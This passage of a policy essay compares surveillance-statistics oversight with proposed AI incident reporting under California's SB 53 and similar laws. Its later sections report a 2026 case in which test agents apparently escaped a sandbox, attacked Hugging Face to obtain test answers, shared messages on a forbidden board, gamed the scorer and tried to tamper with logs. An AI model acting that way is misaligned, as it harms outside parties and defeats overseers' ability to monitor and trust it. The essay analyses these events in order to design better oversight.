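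| Errors by MI5, SIS and GCHQ | 222 | 333 |
| Communications data errors by police, other public bodies and telecommunications companies | 1,551 | 1,730 |
| Potentially serious errors that IPCO investigated | 11 | 9 |
| Errors that the Commissioner judged serious | 2 | 0 |

Public authorities report most of their errors themselves. Leveson regards this as a sign of a healthy culture, and it may be, but it also means the totals depend heavily on what the authorities notice and report. In its chapter on errors, IPCO doesn't say how many of them its inspectors found first.

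A rise in recorded errors can mean that an agency is checking more closely. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets, which are large files mostly about people of no intelligence interest, rose from 43 to 113 after it began to audit its staff's written justifications more strictly. Most were typing mistakes. MI5's other errors fell from 100 to 90. Someone who saw only the total, which rose from 143 to 203, could easily conclude that MI5 had become more careless.

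An agency also can't report an error it doesn't recognise as one. At a 2023 inspection, IPCO found that MI5 had arranged for companies to hand over data voluntarily, although a code of practice restricted such invitations. MI5 and GCHQ both thought their arrangements complied with the code. Leveson called part of their reasoning "wholly unrealistic" and ruled that they had made an error. He accepted, however, that strict compliance would have been unworkable, and the government later removed the rule. Neither agency would have included this in its own count of errors. The FBI's unlogged filter was similar, since the FBI did not think using it counted as a search.

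Inspectors can also be refused documents. In November 2023, inspectors at the Foreign Office asked for documents that officials had cited in applications for secret activity overseas. The Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024 and offered a summary of his conclusions instead. This was the first time any authority had refused the Commissioner a document. Leveson formally demanded the documents under his legal powers, and a new Foreign Secretary handed them over that September. With only the summary, the inspectors would have been in much the same position as the public.

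The figure of zero serious errors covers only errors that caused significant prejudice or harm to someone, and only where the public interest favours telling that person. In four of the nine cases, police went to the home of somebody unconnected with the matter, once during an investigation into child grooming, and Leveson judged that the harm was not significant. The law also excludes errors by telecommunications companies, however harmful, and these companies caused 360 of the 1,730 communications data errors. In *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers*, McNamara (2019) asked who finds out when something goes badly wrong. He pointed out that IPCO had made a policy choice about what to publish on this, and wanted that policy to be clearer.

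IPCO's report is still more useful than an agency's report on itself, mainly because it contains judgements the agencies would not have published. For example, IPCO criticises the Home Office for failing to replace an ageing computer system for intercepted material, and says the rising number of errors at the National Crime Agency is of "substantial concern". ODNI's report explains a lot but contains little criticism of this kind.

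IPCO has less of an advantage in checking the counts, because it collects many of them through a questionnaire sent to the authorities. It found possible double-counting in the returns for 2022 and 2023 and had to correct them. The monthly figures from its own case system add up to 297,899 communications data authorisations in 2024, while the questionnaire produced a total of 345,567. The gap of almost 48,000 includes urgent and national security cases that don't go through IPCO, and cases it handled on other systems, so it isn't evidence of an error. But an outsider can't check whether those categories explain all of it.

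IPCO makes mistakes too. Its report gives the number of applications to identify journalists' sources through communications data as 11 in one chapter and 13 in a table in another. In 2025 it published a chart that significantly undercounted applications because a processing error had filtered some out, according to a notice on its *Correspondence* page. IPCO also authorises much of the activity it oversees, so it is partly assessing its own decisions when it reports on the system.

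The public has to trust the inspector even when an agency's honesty is the issue. MI5 gave the courts false evidence in litigation about an informant known as Agent X, and the inspector, IPCO, investigated. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, the closed version of its report went in July 2026 to the Prime Minister, the Home Secretary, the High Court and the head of the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints, while everyone else has the open version.

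Inspection is also expensive. Applications for communications data rose by 31.5 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while the government cut IPCO's budget for 2025/26 by about 4 per cent, to £15.31 million. IPCO has warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

### Separate counts of the same order

The judge who approves a surveillance order, the agency that serves it and the company that hands over the data each have a record of it. None can alter the others' records, so comparing the records can reveal a mistake without an inspector having to visit all three.

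British experience suggests that this works. Companies made 360 communications data errors in 2024 and reported only 39 of them to IPCO directly. IPCO learned of the other 321 through the public authorities that had received the data. Authorities also noticed anomalies in one company's records that affected every police force. Companies also report on authorities, as when one told IPCO that officers had tried to obtain data without an approved application.

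Americans can't make such comparisons from the published totals. ODNI lists one pen register order and three business-records orders for the whole country in 2025, while Apple reports at least 500 FISA orders for data other than content in the second half of that year. Both figures may well be right, since Apple probably counts each demand it receives, including demands under Section 702, whereas ODNI counts court rulings. But comparing the two wouldn't reveal whether Apple had counted 200 demands twice or ODNI had missed an order.

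| Event | Who has a record | What prevents a comparison of the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Application to the FISA Court | Justice Department and court | One counts final applications by year of filing, the other starts from drafts |
| FISA demand to a company | Agency and company | Different units, bands, and half-yearly company figures against yearly national ones |
| National security letter | FBI and recipient | Bands, and many recipients that publish nothing |
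| Search of data already collected | Agency only | No second record |

The mismatch in reporting periods would be easy to fix on its own. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) point out in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* that the same mismatch exists in ordinary criminal cases, where Google and Microsoft publish every six months and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes once a year. Readers could add two half-years together if the companies gave exact numbers. But with bands, two entries of 0–499 become a yearly range of 0–998, which is too wide to reveal most errors.

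Congress could have the FBI's total checked despite the bands by requiring every recipient to send its exact count to the Administrative Office in confidence. If the FBI reported 8,865 national security letters and the recipients' counts added up to 8,990, the office could publish the difference of 125 without revealing any recipient's number. The parties would first have to agree on what counts as one letter and whether to count letters by date of issue or date of arrival.

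Equal totals wouldn't prove that both sides were right, because a missing order and a duplicate cancel out. Matching individual orders by serial number would be a better check, and it can also give an estimate of how many orders both sides missed. If an agency lists 100 orders, companies list 90, and 81 appear on both lists, the companies recorded 81 per cent of the orders known to the agency. If they also recorded 81 per cent of the others, the true total is 90 / 0.81, or about 111. The two lists together contain 109 different orders, so about two are on neither. This estimate depends on the two sides missing orders for unrelated reasons. If an agency persuaded a company to keep an order off both lists, the estimate would be too low.

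This check works only for events that involve more than one organisation. When an agent searches an FBI database, Google has no record of the search, so the figures at the centre of the argument over warrants would remain unchecked.

### How to add up secret numbers

A confidential comparison requires a body that everyone trusts with the exact counts. Secure multiparty computation removes that need. This family of cryptographic methods lets several parties calculate a result from their private numbers without learning anything about each other's numbers beyond what the result reveals.

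Suppose companies A, B and C received 4, 7 and 2 secret orders and want to publish only the total. They agree to keep only the last two digits of any sum, so 104 becomes 4. Each company splits its count into three shares by choosing two at random and setting the third so that the shares add to the count under this rule. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other companies.

| Company | True count | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
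|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 31 | 58 | 15 |
| B | 7 | 62 | 20 | 25 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 44 | 49 |
| Sum of shares, last two digits | | 2 | 22 | 89 |

Each company adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The three announcements, 2, 22 and 89, add up to 113. Dropping the hundreds digit leaves 13, the correct total of 4 + 7 + 2. B received 58 from A, but A chose its shares at random, so it could have sent 58 whatever its count was.

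The method hides each company's count, but the published total can still reveal information about those counts. A knows that the total is 13 and its own count is 4, so it can work out that B and C received nine orders between them. If A and B share their counts, they can subtract both from 13 and learn that C received two. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because such differencing uses only the published total and what the companies already know. Differencing is harder with more participants. The companies could also add random noise to the total, as in differential privacy, but the total would then be less accurate.

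### A public ledger of sealed court orders

Frankle and his four colleagues, all then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a system for surveillance orders in ordinary American criminal cases. Judges often seal these orders and sometimes forget to unseal them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had proposed a public cover sheet for every sealed order, with basic facts such as the suspected crime and the kind of data. Frankle and colleagues wanted to give the public more assurance while revealing less about each case. Their system works in four steps:

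1. A judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it on a public ledger whose entries nobody can change or delete, along with the date the seal expires. The commitment is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the order but prevents the judge from substituting a different one later.
2. The agency sends its demand to a company and posts its own commitment. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that the email address in the demand is the one the judge approved.
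3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's entry, hands over the data, and posts a commitment and a proof that the data matches the order.
4. When the seal expires, the judge releases the order, and anyone can check it against the original commitment.

The researchers cite a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on someone she was romantically interested in. Under their system, she would have needed a matching entry from a judge. But the proofs they built and tested cover only simple statements, such as that two commitments contain the same address. Such proofs would not show whether a judge had approved surveillance on weak evidence.

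For national totals, each judge splits a count into twelve shares and sends one to each of twelve federal appeals courts, which do the rest of the calculation. The judge's count stays secret as long as at least one court keeps its share safe. With this arrangement, adding up the figures of 1,000 simulated judges, slightly more than the whole federal judiciary, took under 20 seconds once the shares had arrived. When all the judges took part equally in the calculation, a total for 300 took almost eight minutes. Answering questions such as how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times was much slower, and the larger tests took tens of minutes, which is still fast enough for a yearly report.

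The proofs were practical too. An agency would need between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make one. If naming the exact order revealed too much, the agency could prove that its demand matched one of 1,000 orders, and anyone could check this in about a third of a second. The researchers ran their tests on one computer with made-up data, so the results don't account for the delays of a real network or the difficulty of getting hundreds of courts to install the software.

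The system relies on the courts to follow the rules but is designed to catch an agency or company that cheats alone. If an agency demands more than the judge allowed, the company can see this and report it. If the two cheat together, they can avoid posting anything to the ledger. Frankle and colleagues leave that case to the trial judge, who should ask for the ledger entries when prosecutors present the evidence.

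They also suggest using the system for the FISA Court, an application Goldwasser and Park had already explored in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. The safeguard against collusion would be far weaker there, because foreign intelligence seldom reaches a trial, as the six notices in 2025 suggest.

### Counting Americans without identifying them

The dispute over estimating how many Americans' messages the government collects under Section 702 dates back to the drafting of the section. Early versions of the 2008 law would have required regular estimates, but the Bush administration called such estimates "impossible", and Congress dropped the requirement. Dan Coats ruled out an estimate in 2017 but said he would welcome advice from anyone who knew how to produce one.

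In *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2022) observed that the agencies know which email addresses appear in the intercepted messages but often not where the owners live, while email companies know roughly where their users are but not whose messages the agencies have. The agencies can't share their list of addresses because it would reveal their targets, and the law generally forbids the companies to hand over theirs voluntarily.

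Their protocol combines the lists without revealing them. Say the agencies' list includes Alice with three intercepted messages, Bob with five and Chen with two. An email company lists Alice among its users in the United States, and a social network lists both Alice and Bob. The protocol merges the companies' lists so that Alice counts once, finds the overlap with the agencies' list, and adds up the messages. The published result would be two accounts and eight messages, with no names.

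Roughly, the parties scramble the addresses with secret keys so that identical addresses still match. They encrypt the message counts with a method that lets them add the encrypted numbers and decrypt only the sum. No analyst has to look anyone up, which answers the government's objections about privacy and staff time.

Kulshrestha and Mayer tested the protocol and concluded that it was practical at the scale Section 702 requires. A later protocol gives some idea of the possible speed. In *Multiparty Private Set Intersection Cardinality and Its Applications* (2024), researchers counted the items that 16 parties had in common, with about a million items each, in 71 seconds. However, that calculation is simpler, the lists are shorter than a large email company's would be, and the protocol assumes that certain parties don't collude.

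The estimate would cover accounts in the United States, not American citizens, and one person can have several accounts. It would also depend on how well the companies know their users' locations. These flaws are modest because the figure's order of magnitude is currently unknown. Persuading the agencies and several large companies to take part is a harder problem.

Neither this protocol nor the court ledger appears to have gone into official use. Kulshrestha and Mayer released their code as *Multiparty Private Set Operations* (2022), so the obstacle isn't a lack of working software. The campaign group Restore the Fourth was still asking the heads of ODNI and the NSA for an estimate in a later letter, *The NSA Promised a Public Estimate of Section 702 Surveillance*.

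### The event that nobody entered

If company B in the example enters 5 instead of 7, the method gives a total of 11, which is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. A cryptographic proof can show that a total follows from the numbers the parties entered, but not that they entered every event. Frankle and colleagues write that technology alone can't make a log correspond to what happened. The NSA could likewise leave a database out of Kulshrestha and Mayer's calculation, and nothing would show that the estimate was too low. If the FBI had attached a proof to its yearly search totals before 2025, the proof would have been valid even though the database had recorded none of the clicks on the filter.

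Automatic logging is the most direct remedy. A database can run each search only after logging it, so staff don't have to remember to report anything. Similarly, a company could withhold data sought under a court order until the agency's entry appeared on the ledger. If the system also posted a daily commitment to its log, nobody could quietly delete an entry afterwards.

A system logs an action only if its designers recognised that it needed recording, and only while the data stays inside the system. If an analyst copies data onto a laptop and searches it there, the main database does not log the search. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their removable devices, such as memory sticks and laptops. Both were unable to find a considerable number of them. Some of the missing devices might have held top secret material, though most had encryption or a PIN.

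Random audits can find such gaps if the auditor samples from a source independent of the official count, such as raw server records or case files. The auditor could pick 300 events at random from that source and look for each in the count. Checking entries already in the count would show whether they are accurate, but not whether others are missing. If 1 per cent of the source's events were missing from the count, the chance of finding all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Finding all 300 would therefore be good evidence that the count omitted less than 1 per cent of the events in that source.

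Large manual audits are feasible. In 2011 the NSA manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 internet transactions, according to a letter quoted by the blog emptywheel. Even a small discovery can justify a wider search. When MI5 found that a covert camera had stayed accessible after its authorisation ended, it reviewed its other cameras and found ten more cases in which a camera had kept taking pictures or staff had cancelled the authorisation too late.

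If an agency doesn't record an activity on any system, an auditor has nothing to sample, and the public may have to depend on an insider such as Snowden. Insiders can also use a lawful channel to tell an overseer about such activity without making secrets public. Anyone, including current and former staff, can take serious concerns to IPCO. It received three new disclosures in 2024. It found the first unsubstantiated, closed the second for lack of information, and was still investigating the third, about the prison service, when it wrote its report. Three disclosures from about 600 authorities might mean there was little to report, or that few people knew of the channel or dared to use it.

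## Reporting designs for AI oversight

The same problems with units, gaps and checking will soon arise for AI. California's Office of Emergency Services must give the state legislature a yearly summary of serious incidents at the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the office's entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due a year later. The European Union collects incident reports but is not required to publish a yearly total. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes results from its own tests without naming the models.

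| | Who reports | What counts | What stays secret | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Developers of the largest models; the public may report too | "Critical safety incidents" that the emergency office has reviewed | Developers' names, original reports, trade secrets, security details | The emergency office |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Developers of the largest models, if the models have a link to the state | The same kinds of incident, once a new state office has reviewed them | The same | The new office |
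| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incidents" | Trade secrets, source code, security details | The European AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute itself | Test results, not incidents | Which model got which result | Mainly the institute |

### What California and New York will count

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or plan to. They must tell the emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives four kinds:

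1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and a death or injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
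4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The yearly report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous report. SB 53 does not require a breakdown by kind or an exact count. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public, so the yearly report may omit an incident that only outsiders noticed. The law sets no deadline for reviews, so an incident from November could miss the January report and appear a year later. Developers must send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, but the yearly report does not have to cover these summaries.

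The California State Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis, describes an earlier draft of the bill that was stronger than the final law. Under that draft, the Attorney General would have published a yearly summary of all incident and whistleblower reports, and developers would have undergone outside audits every year from 2030. The final law does not require audits. It requires the incident summary to go to the legislature and the governor and does not mention the public, although the state's register has a column for a link to the summary.

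The Attorney General must produce a separate yearly summary of whistleblower reports, also starting in January 2027. It covers only reports from employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says that late amendments narrowed this group. The summary may therefore omit a report from an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming, even though older state law still protects her from retaliation. It also omits concerns that staff raise only with their employer. If four safety researchers report the same danger, SB 53 leaves unclear whether that counts as one report or four.

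New York's law is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days, once they have facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but the final law has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

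Both California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, but California would not, so California's total could become incomplete and fall simply because developers had started reporting to the federal government. Congress might also end both states' series. A Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

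*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, calls the law a critical first step. It adds that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Confidential reports in Europe and unnamed models in Britain

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than California's and includes serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 78 obliges officials to keep trade secrets and security information confidential. The AI Office may therefore get much better information than California's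 emergency office, while the European public sees no total.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models itself, so it does not depend on developers to report their own failures. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pools results from more than 30 models. In one comparison, the institute's experts needed ten minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. This is useful evidence that safeguards can improve. But the report doesn't identify the two models, so a hospital or laboratory can't use the comparison to buy the safer product.

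In an earlier report from May 2024, the institute gave five models colours instead of names. Readers could see that the Red model did well on one test and badly on another, which a pooled average would have hidden. Colours keep an outlier visible without openly identifying it, so they suit a small group of developers better than an average does.

### Five developers and a total of nine

The US government knows how many FISA orders it has obtained, so the argument is over how much to reveal. The developer usually learns of an AI incident first, and the government may never find out. Developers also have commercial reasons to stay quiet. An incident can embarrass them in front of customers and investors, and a full account could reveal how they train their models or which security flaws remain unfixed.

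Publishing an exact count is less dangerous for AI incidents than for surveillance orders. A small number of orders can tip off a spy, but a hacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a developer had two incidents. The dangerous information is in details such as the flaw an agent used to escape. So the case for obscuring exact counts is weaker for AI incidents than for FISA orders, but the case for withholding technical descriptions, at least until someone has fixed the flaw, is stronger.

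A better argument for anonymity is that a developer that expects bad headlines may stop looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem.

Anonymity is hard to achieve with so few developers. Suppose five developers have 0, 0, 1, 1 and 7 incidents in a year, and the state publishes only the total of nine. Nine incidents can be divided among five developers in 715 ways, so the public can't tell whether the whole industry has a problem or one company does. The company with seven incidents, however, can subtract its own count and learn that its four rivals had two between them.

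Bands would make this worse. If each developer reported a band of 0–9, all five entries would be identical, and a 0–9 band for the total would also fit a year with no incidents. Random noise would prevent exact subtraction, but an average error of 10, which was tolerable for the email provider with 37 demands, would exceed a total of nine.

The state could instead publish the five counts without names, which would let readers see the outlier. The company with seven would learn that its rivals had 0, 0, 1 and 1, rather than just that they had two in all, but this seems a minor disclosure. Journalists might guess which company had seven, especially after a well-known incident, but they would probably also speculate if the state published only the total.

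Even then, the outlier may not be the least careful company. Suppose its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, worked for 700 million hours that year, while those at each of the two companies with one incident worked for 50 million. With seven incidents, it would have had one per 100 million hours, half the rate of the other two companies. It might also monitor better and so notice more of what goes wrong, just as MI5 recorded more errors when it audited its staff more strictly.

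Small totals also vary a lot by chance. If the industry averages nine independent incidents a year, about 7 per cent of years will have 14 or more, and between 5 and 6 per cent will have four or fewer, even if safety doesn't change. A legislature that compared one good year with one bad year could easily credit or blame a new law for the difference.

### One break-in, 700 agents and perhaps no reportable incident

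The example assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as one incident. An attack in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to agree. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's agents with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to beSpacific's repost of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, not the one or two people had first assumed, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking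 incident* (2026) reported. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages and files on a board they weren't supposed to have.

Other sources counted different things. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 "attacker actions", which state attorneys general cite in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI first described two models, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report of three.

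| What counts as one | July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|
| A critical safety incident under SB 53, according to California's emergency office | 0 |
| A coordinated attack on Hugging Face | 1 |
| An AI model behind the agents | 2 or 3 |
| A customer dataset that agents accessed | 5 |
| An agent that joined the attack | about 700 |
| An agent that used the message board | about 1,200 |
| An attacker action | more than 17,000 |
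| A message or file on the board | more than 70,000 |

One could also count breaches, which would give three for this attack. The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment, took over part of another company's infrastructure to attack from, and then entered Hugging Face's systems. METR left out the earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which a different investigator might have treated as part of the same event.

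A single attack is the most sensible unit for a public total, since the number of agents depends partly on how many copies of a model the developer was running. But the report should also include the number of agents, because "one incident" could mean either an attack by many agents or one agent accessing a website by accident.

The zero in the table matters most for California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If no developer reported anything else, the state's first summary could show no critical safety incidents for a year in which hundreds of AI agents attacked a company. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

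Snow's reading is defensible. Three of the four kinds of incident require more actual harm than the attack caused, so it could only be the fourth kind, deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena, who went through the conditions in July, thought the test arguably did not rule the attack out, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and not to provoke a real attack. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest condition to meet.

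METR published evidence of deception 16 days after Snow's statement. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings for Redwood Research. The agents had worked for days on ways to make the test's scoring program accept their cheating, and had tried to tamper with logs. This strengthens the argument that the attack met the deception condition, but not necessarily the one on catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena also point out a practical flaw in the definition. An authority may need a detailed investigation to know whether a model deceived anyone, but the developer has to report only if it did.

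The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classifies a report about the escapes as a "hazard", not an "incident", on the grounds that no direct harm had yet occurred. A reader who counted only incidents in the OECD's database would miss the report.

OpenAI's own totals are also in dispute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count incidents the same way, the public knew of at most about a third. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. OpenAI said, with some reason, that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events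 (Fortune, 2026). In August, the company had asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Outsiders can help test such totals. In September, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission, according to Fortune. An inspector could check whether each of these cases appears in the developer's internal log. If the log contained only 15 out of 20, the developer would probably have missed other cases too.

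### Six designs and how developers could game them

Publishing an exact count after a short delay would suit legislators who want to know whether incidents are becoming more common. Six months would often be long enough to repair a flaw, whereas after three years the figures would describe models that hardly anyone still used. A developer could lower its count by merging unrelated events, or raise a rival's count by demanding that the authority split the rival's incidents. The authority therefore needs a published counting rule, which might treat events as one incident if they have the same cause and the developer has not regained control in between. A developer could still lower its count by failing to investigate a strange entry in its logs, which no counting rule can prevent.

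Bands that widen with size are a poor choice for grave incidents, since all five developers in the example would fall into the lowest band. They could work for more frequent events, such as blocked misuse attempts or minor rule-breaking by agents. With the bands from the email example, 27 incidents would appear as 25–49 and 80 as 50–99, so a reader could still see the disagreement in OpenAI's case. But a developer with 49 events in December would have an incentive to delay classifying a fiftieth until January.

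Severity classes tell readers how much harm the incidents did, which neither a total nor a band can. They work best if the tests are about observable facts and not a model's motives:

| Class | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | An agent got past a control but stayed inside the developer's own systems |
| 2 | An agent used an outsider's system without permission |
| 3 | An outsider lost money, a working service or control of private data |
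| 4 | Someone died or suffered a serious injury |

These classes are illustrative and not part of any law. The Hugging Face attack would be in class 3 because of the customer datasets, and nobody would have to decide whether the agents had been deceptive. The classes would also let the public distinguish a company with seven class 1 incidents from one with a single class 4 incident. The obvious way to cheat is to stop investigating before the damage becomes clear, so the authority should make the final classification and revise it when new facts emerge. Arnold and Llerena likewise want reporting to begin before harm occurs, based on whether an event is unexpected, indicates dangerous abilities or exposes a security failure.

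Customers and foreign governments may care less about national totals than about whether they can trust a particular developer. For them, an inspectorate could publish a verdict on each company, as the IAEA does for each state. The verdict could be that the developer's incident log appeared complete, that inspectors had found no omissions but had not finished checking, or that they could not reach a conclusion. Verdicts would be only as reliable as the inspectors' access allowed, and developers could try to negotiate that access in advance.

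OpenAI decided which period METR would investigate, and the investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded, according to Mission Local. METR still learned a lot about what the agents did. But a favourable verdict within that scope could not have cleared OpenAI of negligence, and a customer who read only the verdict might think that it had. Inspectors should therefore set their own scope and print it next to the verdict.

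Canaries seem attractive because a developer could easily announce every month that none of its agents had entered an outside system without permission. But unlike a company with a national security letter, a developer would normally be free to disclose the incident itself, so it would not need to signal by silence. The statement would work as a signed assurance, and SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception would cover most honest ignorance. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says that it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. A canary would have been false for those days even if OpenAI had been entirely sincere. Developers with poor monitoring could keep issuing canaries longest because they would miss more incidents.

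Warrant canaries might be more useful if a government secretly ordered a developer to alter a model or hand over its weights. A gag order could then apply, and the law is unsettled on whether a company under such an order may let its canary lapse.

None of these short publications gives enough detail to prevent a repeat. Engineers and regulators need a full account of the case. A developer could give that account to an overseer with security clearance, who would publish a summary. SB 53 requires developers to report only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list many other details officials would need, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long the developer took to notice, and whether there had been warning signs. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies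 to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

Developers can defeat this design by swamping the overseer with trivial reports or sending a few carefully edited ones. The overseer therefore needs a legal power to demand the raw records, like the power Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner used against the Foreign Office. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had not released the logs he had requested. California's complaint alleges that even subpoenas produced little more than public material and redacted messages.

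These weaknesses favour a combination of designs, in which developers would send full reports to an overseer that could inspect their logs. The overseer would publish exact counts by severity class and show the spread across developers without naming them. It could publish verdicts on particular companies once its inspectors had enough experience to know what they were likely to miss. None of the sources on AI reporting proposes exactly this arrangement, which is inferred from the record of surveillance statistics and nuclear safeguards. It would cost far more than the reports that California and New York have planned.

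### What an international body could publish

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a way for governments to check one another's compliance with an agreement to limit dangerous AI development. An international organisation would certify whole countries, rather than individual companies, for meeting oversight standards. Other governments could then ban imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. The organisation could hardly keep the list of certified countries secret, because customs officers would need it to enforce the bans, but it could keep the supporting evidence confidential, as the IAEA does. Because failing certification could restrict a country's trade, governments would have strong reasons to lobby the inspectors.

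Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) focuses on how inspectors could gather evidence. In his proposal, AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors could later examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to show that its declared training run had produced the snapshots.

Random sampling might let such a body publish more than the IAEA can. The IAEA has good reason to hide its detection targets, but a cheat gains little from learning a sampling rate that is the same for every chip. If an illegal training run used 1,000 chips and inspectors examined a random 1 per cent of all chips, the chance of missing every chip in the run would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99^1000). The body could publish that number with its verdict. The calculation covers only chips that the inspectors know about. A secret data centre would pose the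 same problem as Iraq's undeclared buildings, which is why Shavit also wanted to monitor the supply of chips.

Governments have begun with more modest steps. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries that sign a confidentiality agreement, as Arnold and Llerena note. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel helps governments warn each other but does not in itself inform anyone else. If every message became public, officials would probably send fewer. The two governments could safely publish how many warnings they exchange each year, but a low number could mean either that there were few incidents or that neither side trusted the other enough to report them.

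### A specimen yearly report

The specimen uses the five developers with nine incidents and the four severity classes. It leaves out names because California and New York laws require anonymity. All the figures are invented.

| AI safety incidents, 2029 | |
|---|---|
| Total | Nine: five in class 1, three in class 2, one in class 3 and none in class 4. |
| Spread | Two developers had no incidents, two had one each and one had seven. The developer with seven also ran most of the agents. |
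| Unit | Events count as one incident if they have the same cause and the developer has not regained control in between. The number of agents makes no difference. Each incident goes in the highest class that it meets. |
| Scale | The incidents involved about 340 agents and six outside organisations. The five developers' agents worked for about 1 billion hours during the year. |
| Coverage | All five developers above the legal computing threshold, including their tests and internal use. Smaller developers, and people who run downloaded models themselves, are outside the count. |
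| Period | Incidents that began in 2029 and reached the office by 31 March 2030. |
| Who noticed first | Developers noticed five, outsiders three and the office's inspectors one. |
| Known gaps | One developer kept no logs for one test system in January and February. The office is still investigating two other events, which are not in the total. |
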